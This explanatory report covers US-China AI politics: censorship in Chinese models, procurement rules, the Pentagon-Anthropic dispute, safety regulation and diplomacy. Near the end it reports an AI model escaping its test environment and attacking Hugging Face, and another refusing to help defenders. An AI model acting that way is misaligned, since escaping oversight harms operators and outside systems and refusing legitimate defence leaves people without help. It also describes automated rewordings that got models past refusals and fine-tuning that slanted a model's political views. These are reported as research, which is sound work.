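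Ordinary users may be able to get round a model's refusals without retraining it. Liu and colleagues ran an automated search for rewordings of requests for help with authoritarian acts, such as rigging an election. The search eventually got Chinese models to help in about three-quarters of the cases where they had first refused in English. It succeeded against Claude in only 8 per cent of cases. The Chinese models' refusals therefore mostly make such help harder to get, and a model that refuses often is not necessarily hard to get round.

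### State media in models made outside China

An experiment by Waight and colleagues shows how political control can affect a model whose developer never tried to censor it. They gave extra training to Meta's Llama 2, chosen because its original training data contained little or no Chinese state media. After training on 6,400 examples of state-scripted news, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original almost 80 per cent of the time, according to Osmonbekov. After 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic, whereas the original had called the country an autocracy.

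Concentrating state media at the end of training affects a model more than mixing the same documents into trillions of words of other text. The experiment therefore shows that such text can change a model, but it does not measure how much it has changed any commercial model.

Commercial models seem to have absorbed some Chinese state-coordinated media. Several Claude and GPT models completed distinctive phrases from it between 3 and nearly 10 per cent of the time. Raters also found answers in Chinese more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than answers in English in 84 per cent of comparisons for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Claude Opus.

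*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) also found signs of censorship in every model it tested, including Western ones. It examined the models' output with a classifier trained to recognise Chinese text that censors had sanitised. Waight and colleagues found that models also gave more favourable answers about other countries with little press freedom when asked in the local language, so the effect is not unique to China.

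Training text is therefore a good explanation for a pro-government slant, especially in Chinese, but a much weaker one for refusals. GPT-4o favoured the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English, yet it refused none of Pan and Xu's 145 questions in Chinese, while DeepSeek refused more than a third.

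## Do American politics and procurement rules change what American models say and do?

Federal purchasing has changed what American developers let the government do with their models, but the evidence that it has changed what the models tell the public is much weaker. President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" covers only the models that agencies buy, and developers had started revising political answers before he signed it. The Defense Department put far more pressure on Anthropic in 2026, when it blacklisted the company after failing to get two limits removed from its contract terms. Anthropic kept the limits, and two federal courts have since disagreed about the blacklisting.

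### What the "woke AI" order requires

The order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) allows agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and admit when the evidence is incomplete. Ideological neutrality forbids slanting answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

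A supplier can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. A model whose answers favor certain views could therefore qualify if its developer disclosed those views.

The order is less neutral. It calls DEI a threat to reliable AI, lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among DEI's concepts, and gives only left-wing examples of bias. One example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. A commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, raises the question of what freedom from "dogmas" such as DEI means in practice. A truthful summary of research on unconscious bias might satisfy the first principle and still offend an official applying the second.

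In December 2025, White House budget director Russell Vought (2025) gave agencies their instructions in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. His version of the neutrality principle leaves out the words "such as DEI". Every supplier must provide an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks or test scores, user guides, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Large developers already publish most of this.

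An agency may also ask for system prompts, the kinds of answers that filters block, and the supplier's own bias test results. It may ask which changes the developer made to comply with any government other than the US federal government. That question could reveal Chinese political restrictions, but it also covers European and US state laws. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

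A supplier that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. The order does not cover what the company offers the public, and in it Trump accepted that the federal government should be slow to dictate how privately sold models work. A direct rule on political answers would also face an obvious free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Developers can sell agencies a separate version, but maintaining one model is cheaper, so federal terms could still influence the public product.

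The motive was mostly domestic. The order never mentions China, and at the signing Trump attacked "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The AI Action Plan, published the same day, linked the procurement policy more closely to China by putting it in the same section as a plan to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship.

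### Have the models' answers changed?

Some developers changed how their models handle politics months before the order. In February 2025 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, to instruct them to have no agenda of their own and to present views from across the spectrum. In April Meta announced that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 per cent of questions on disputed political and social topics, down from 7 per cent for an earlier model. It also said that leading models had historically leaned left.

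Users agreed with Meta that models leaned left. In May 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall published a study in which about 10,000 Americans judged answers by 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. Developers therefore had a commercial reason to change their models, regardless of what the government did.

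The largest documented shift in this period came from Grok's owner, Elon Musk, who had complained publicly about the model's earlier answers. *The New York Times* put 41 political questions to different versions of Grok and found that, by 11 July 2025, updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of them. That was 12 days before Trump signed the order.

Two companies published tests for political bias after the order. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that, on roughly 500 prompts, GPT-5 showed about 30 per cent less political bias than the company's earlier models. But GPT-5 came out only 15 days after the order, which left little time to retrain it in response. Anthropic's test, published in November, used 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an argument in favour of a Democratic policy and one for an argument in favour of the Republican alternative. A model passed if it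 gave both sides comparable help.

| Model | Even-handed pairs in Anthropic's test |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Claude did the grading, which covered only one meaning of neutrality, equal help for two sides. Anthropic also said it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, under the previous administration.

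None of these studies identifies an effect of the order. They used different questions and measures, so their results can't be combined to track change from before the order to after it. Changes made before July 2025 could still reflect political influence, because companies could see after the 2024 election what the new administration disliked. A better test would be to ask the public and government versions of a developer's model the same questions, or to compare companies that sell to agencies with companies that do not.

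### The quarrel over military use

The effect of government customers on what a model does is easier to document. Anthropic built a special version of Claude, Claude Gov, for national security users. The commercial Claude's safeguards can intervene when they detect harmful activity, while those in Claude Gov only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes these arrangements. By January 2026, the terms for military partners also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

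Two limits remained, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. They existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough to wage lethal warfare on its own.

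The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, threatening otherwise to label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was treating the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

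Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the official whose memo justified the designation, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The published wording allowed all lawful uses but barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy required human control. An amendment days later barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also kept control of its safety filters and limited the models to the cloud. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". The main difference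 on weapons is that OpenAI's limit, unlike Anthropic's, depends on existing law and policy, some of which the department can change itself.

Both sides appealed to national security. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, and cited an executive's questions about Claude's use in one. On this account, the department was concerned more about controlling its own tools in wartime than about China. In his public refusal, Amodei used China to show his company's loyalty, pointing out that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off Chinese-owned customers and had supported strong chip controls. Anthropic's lawyer later argued that the government normally reserved the supply-risk label for companies from adversary countries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*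 (2026).

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on the older law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could alter a model once the department had installed it. The department had to test and approve each new version first. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

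The judge also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment. The department had accepted the same two limits for two years, given Anthropic a top-secret clearance and raised no supply chain concern until the dispute became public.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon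 cannot keep using old versions forever.

Different statutes explain only part of the disagreement. The appeals court also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Some evidence supports each reading. The refusal clearly started the dispute, but a buyer that only wanted different terms could have switched suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch. The majority's concern about future training would also apply to OpenAI, which, under its published terms, kept more technical control over its models than Anthropic had over Claude Gov.

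On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

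### Is this the same kind of influence as China's?

| | American purchasing rules | Chinese content rules |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Contract terms; a supplier can lose the contract | Binding law, with fines and suspension of the service |
| Who is covered | Companies that sell models to federal agencies | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China |
| Can a company refuse? | Yes, if it gives up the sales, though Anthropic was also blacklisted | Only by staying out of the public market |
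| Can a court intervene? | Yes; courts have ruled both for and against the government | A company can challenge some penalties, but the Communist Party leads the courts |

People who see the American and Chinese rules as alike can point out that each government uses access to customers to make developers adopt its idea of an acceptable model. Both also use vague terms, and a company that can't tell what counts as an "ideological dogma" or a breach of "core socialist values" has a reason to avoid anything officials might dislike.

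Anthropic's case strengthens this argument because the government did much more than decline to buy. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. Government lawyers told the California court that the label did not stop contractors from using Claude for other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, but only after the broader threat had frightened customers.

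What happened to Claude is one reason not to treat American and Chinese controls as alike. Anthropic kept both limits, criticised the government openly and won in one court, and it still sells Claude to the public. A Chinese developer that refused to censor its chatbot could not lawfully offer it to the public in China. Chinese regulators also test a model's political answers before launch, while the American order applies only to federal purchases and relies largely on suppliers' own documents. Chinese law shields the state from criticism, whereas the American order favours one side of a domestic argument but does not stop a model from criticising the president.

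These differences are large enough that "censorship" describes the Chinese system's effect on what models tell the public, but not the American order's. The two countries are more alike in how they treat companies that depend on government business. The comparison there depends on what happens to a company that refuses the government's terms. If it loses only the contract, the government is acting as a customer. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the appeals court, warned that the majority's reading would let the government go further, so that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

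## Does competition between the two countries weaken safety rules?

Competition with China has given American officials and companies an argument against safety rules, but that argument has not always prevailed. Trump ended federal reporting requirements for large models partly in the name of American leadership. In 2025, however, Congress twice declined to override state AI laws, and California and New York passed rules for frontier developers. Fear of adversaries has also led Washington to test models more closely. China's limited attention to catastrophic risks seems to stem more from its government's own priorities than from the race. The two governments have agreed to talk about AI, but neither has accepted a limit on what its developers may build.

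### The case for putting speed first

People who oppose safety rules because of China usually argue that frontier AI will bring large military and economic advantages. If a rule delays American developers and China adopts nothing similar, they expect Chinese developers to catch up or take the lead. In their view, the rule would make American models safer, but the most capable models would then come from a country that never accepted it.

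The country that leads in AI may also have more say over other countries' rules, because they build on its products and it has more to offer in negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this case in May 2026, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He doubted that the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead, and said Washington would put American practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world".

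If AI speeds up AI research, the argument becomes stronger. A lead of a few months could then grow by itself, and a country might permanently lose the lead after a short delay.

This argument applies only to rules that slow a country's own developers enough to matter and have no equivalent in the rival country. Someone who accepts it can still support chip controls, which slow the rival, or security rules that make models harder to steal.

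### How the argument has fared in American lawmaking

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it within hours of taking office in January 2025. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) reports that he called the requirement one of Biden's "radical practices" and a threat to the American lead over China. But the 2024 Republican platform had already promised the repeal, citing "Radical Leftwing ideas" as well as lost innovation, so Trump would probably have revoked the order even without Chinese competition.

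Supporters of a ban on state AI laws relied more heavily on the argument about competition with China. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on such laws, and its backers warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race. OpenAI had asked for relief from state rules in March, in a submission describing a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but failed.

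Trump then acted alone, signing an order in December 2025 that described a "race with adversaries" and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so these laws remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides them. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override them since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

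The same pressure can change a law without stopping it, as in California. In 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that federal rules would put the United States in a better position to lead on global standards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill for a different reason, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost without considering how people used them.

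A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, follow them and report serious incidents, but it contains no shutdown requirement. New York passed a similar law in December 2025, the same month as Trump's order. Both laws mostly require things that leading developers already did or had promised to do. That probably made the laws easier to pass, because it is harder to argue that rules which take little time to follow will slow American companies in the race with China.

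A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would freeze state laws on AI development for three years but also order twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). House Democrats opposed it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and one safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Two weeks later, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described Congress as "frozen" on AI.

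Developers would object to fifty different sets of state rules even if China had no AI industry, so mentions of China in these debates are weak evidence that competition with China decided anyone's vote. The administration also put another priority ahead of that competition when it forced Anthropic to withdraw the leading American model for 18 days in June 2026. The withdrawal hurt the American lead more directly than any state law has so far.

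### Does dropping rules make a country safer?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) is the most direct reply to the race argument. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, does not dispute that AI matters to national security, but concludes that deregulation could deliver the security its supporters promise only if three assumptions were true: that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers down a great deal, and that racing ahead makes a country safer.

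Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. Permanently giving up safety rules for an advantage that disappears within months would be a bad trade. The percentages are a poor measure, for the same reasons as other scores from the voting site Arena, and the gap on a broader index grew again in the autumn of 2026. But Epoch AI's average lag of seven months supports the point that leads are short, and no American lead since 2023 has lasted much more than a year.

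A short lead could still be decisive if it came when AI begins to do most AI research. Supporters of the race argument care most about that period, and past gaps do not show how quickly a rival could catch up then. Abiri's evidence is therefore stronger against deregulating for everyday commercial advantage than against deregulating because that period is expected soon.

Abiri also argues that good rules often help innovation, because companies invest more readily when they know what the law requires. Some of the evidence comes from environmental regulation, which a research review found generally has small effects on competitiveness. Abiri credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD, but both also benefited from large subsidies. The claim that investment flows towards regulated markets fits AI badly, because the United States has few binding federal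 AI rules and attracts far more private AI investment than any other country. However, its capital markets and existing companies explain much of that investment.

A better test is how much time a particular rule takes. If the government examined every new model for 30 days before release, the delay would take up about a seventh of a seven-month lead. The loss would not grow with each model, because the developer could train the next one during the wait. A rule that stopped training for 30 days each time would take up more of the lead, because the delays would add up.

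China's experience also shows that a country can require review before release and still advance quickly. Its developers have needed government approval for public chatbots since 2023, yet they closed much of the gap with American developers, who needed none. Catching up is easier than leading, however, so the approvals may still have slowed them.

Abiri argues that racing could make a country less safe in each of three periods, because the danger from its own models could outweigh the benefit of having them first. In the near term, weaker rules leave cyberattacks and mass disinformation unchecked. Over the next few years, models could help small groups make biological weapons, and deregulation would remove checks such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Later, countries might rush to deploy systems that nobody can control.

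This part of the argument conflicts with the point about short leads. If abilities spread within months, American rules on their own mostly just delay the arrival of dangerous ones. Chinese open-weight models are only months behind American ones in hacking, and anyone who downloads one can remove its guardrails.

The time gained from a lead is still useful if defenders get the model first. Anthropic initially gave Mythos only to selected organisations, and Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks to fix their software flaws before helping smaller ones. This kind of policy needs a lead, because attackers may otherwise get the ability first, and a rule that gives defenders early access, because otherwise both groups get it at the same time.

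Abiri's article implies that if deregulation harms the country that does it, that country should keep its rules even when its rival drops them. This goes further than the title, which suggests a trap in which each country deregulates because the other might. People who think a lead in AI is worth the added risk will want a reciprocal agreement before committing to keep the rules, and this is probably the real disagreement between the two sides.

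### Company pledges under competition

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. In February 2026 it dropped this unilateral promise. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. This is the race argument applied to companies. Anthropic kept other commitments, including regular reports on the risks of its models.

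Critics answered that Anthropic was helping to create the race it used as an excuse. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", because the company warned against AI that improves itself while trying to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision and had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. A pledge to pause that lapses under competition also lapses when it is most needed, because a company with no close competitors gives up little by waiting.

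Anthropic's reason is sound if its rivals would have carried on regardless and if its presence at the frontier makes them more careful. Outsiders can't test either claim well. The decision was only partly about China. Anthropic's closest competitors were OpenAI and Google, and it would have faced nearly the same pressure from them if every Chinese laboratory had closed. A domestic rule that bound all American developers equally could relieve that part of the pressure without Beijing's agreement.

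OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly.

State law does little to stop companies from weakening their safety pledges. Under California's SB 53, a large developer may revise its published safety plan as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The public can then see that the company has weakened a pledge, but the state can't require it to keep the old one.

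### Safety work in China

Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a legal duty, not a research goal. Contacts told them that developers found the existing rules burdensome and that laboratories' priorities largely left out the risk of losing control of a model. Chinese regulators concentrate on political content, so a chatbot can pass a demanding test without anyone checking whether it could help a terrorist make a weapon.

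Several contacts also blamed American chip controls, arguing that a laboratory short of compute has less to spare for testing and is more likely to cut corners. This is plausible for some safety research, which can require training many versions of a model, but less convincing for ordinary testing, which takes little compute. If DeepSeek had V4-Pro write a billion tokens of test answers, it would use about 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 0.001 per cent of the model's main training run. Skilled staff and time before a launch are probably scarcer than chips for ordinary testing.

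The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, ranked the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba well below the leaders in its December 2025 safety index. It also ranked two American companies, xAI and Meta, well below the leaders, though neither was short of chips, so a chip shortage may not fully explain the Chinese companies' low rankings. The index relies heavily on what companies publish, so it may miss work that Chinese laboratories do privately.

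Most of the evidence about attitudes inside Chinese laboratories comes from conversations around one conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Graylin and colleagues do not name most of the people they spoke to. Those people wanted Washington to remove companies from its blacklists and ease its controls, which gave them a reason to say the controls harmed safety. Nobody has published data showing that a Chinese developer tested a model less because it lacked compute.

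The growth of Chinese testing institutes is easier to verify, because they publish their work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory studies the safety of AI agents and runs OpenCompass, a system that compares language and image models on hundreds of tests. Tsinghua University works on international testing standards. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance studies risks, including catastrophic ones. China linked several of these bodies in a network, the China AI Safety and Development Association, instead of setting up a single national institute. It presented the network around the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

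These institutes have less power than one might expect from their technical skill. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can require a private company to hand over a model before release, or that its findings affect regulatory approval. The laboratory also builds its own models, so it would be testing its competitors' products. US government testers have also depended on developers' cooperation, but American officials have shown that they will threaten export controls against companies that don't cooperate.

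### When rivalry produces rules

Concern about hostile states can also lead a government to regulate, because a model that helps American programmers find flaws in software can help foreign hackers too. Biden's reporting requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a law meant for national defence. Trump repealed the requirement, but 16 months later his White House was considering a review of new models by the National Security Agency and other bodies. Loesel attributes the change to Mythos. In the same week, several more leading laboratories agreed to let CAISI test their models before release.

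China was only part of that concern, since criminals could also misuse such a model. Still, the administration had rejected safety testing as a burden and accepted it once the danger looked like a security threat. The voluntary order of June 2026 followed within weeks.

Rivalry seems to favour security rules over consumer protections. Officials who fear an adversary have a reason to test models for hacking and weapons risks, protect model weights from theft and check customers' identities. They have no similar reason to deal with biased hiring tools or chatbots that harm children, and a national ban on state AI laws could remove protections in those areas. Competition with China could therefore lead the United States to tighten its security rules while weakening its consumer rules.

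Loesel warns that security reviews can expand into political ones. A government that controls the release of models can begin by asking about cyber weapons and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel's example is China, where a registry of algorithms became an approval system that enforces political requirements on content. The analogy is limited because Beijing intended to control content from the start. But it shows that Americans can argue for fewer rules by citing China both as a competitor that will win if the US regulates and as a warning of what regulation becomes.

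### Attempts at joint limits

An agreement that bound both countries would directly address the race argument, because neither would fall behind the other by being careful. Attempts to reach one in 2026 led to some contact between the governments but no limits on models.

| Attempt | Who took part | What it produced | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing summit, May | Trump and Xi | Talks on guardrails | A signed agreement |
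| Washington summit, September | Trump and Xi | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | A public definition of an incident |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July | China and 28 other countries | Training and help for developing countries | Limits on frontier models |
| Shenzhen summit, November | Trump and Xi | An understanding on military AI | Published details |
| Paris Call, November | Six countries and ten companies | Promises of outside testing and shared alerts | Deadlines and common risk limits |

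The May talks ended with nothing signed (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September the two sides agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

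The incident channel could help in a crisis, but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify. In one case from the summer, according to Graylin and colleagues, an OpenAI model escaped from its isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An American model refused to help with the defence, so the defenders used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Although the incident involved both American and Chinese models, neither government has said whether it would have to report a similar one.

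Before the November summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The agreement he announced afterwards was about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Under the second version, a person could launch an operation and leave the choice of targets to AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

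The pledge extends a November 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It may reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it does not affect how either country trains or releases commercial models. On the day of the summit, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). China gives up little by taking this position while its developers trail, since a joint slowdown would hold back the leader more. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

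China has meanwhile built its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, founded it in Shanghai on 16 July. No major Western democracy was among them. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years to participants from developing countries. WAICO's work overlaps with a fund the United Nations has proposed, so it could complement the UN's efforts or compete with them.

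The example of WAICO partly supports the claim that the leader in AI sets the norms. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's attempt to write the rules would gain little support without impressive models. But those models were months behind the American ones when WAICO began, and they attracted other countries because they were cheap and anyone could download them. A country can apparently gain influence over AI rules without having the best model, which weakens the case for giving up safety rules to stay slightly ahead.

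Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. France and Canada did, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but Google and Meta did not. The Next Web reported that signatories promised outside testing only "where appropriate". Two of the leading American developers still made a public commitment that Google, their main American rival, had not. Competition did not prevent this, perhaps because the commitment required so little.

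Graylin and colleagues heard more support in Shanghai for narrow technical cooperation than for a treaty on superintelligence. Several Chinese contacts suggested, unprompted, an international standard for safety tests modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work. Another proposal is based on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies followed common procedures while remaining adversaries. For AI, the two countries would agree on what counts as an incident, how to report it and which test results each would accept from the other. They could do this without sharing weights or slowing any model's development, so neither side has much reason to refuse for fear of falling behind. Distrust is a bigger obstacle, since the same Chinese contacts doubted that Washington would keep an agreement.
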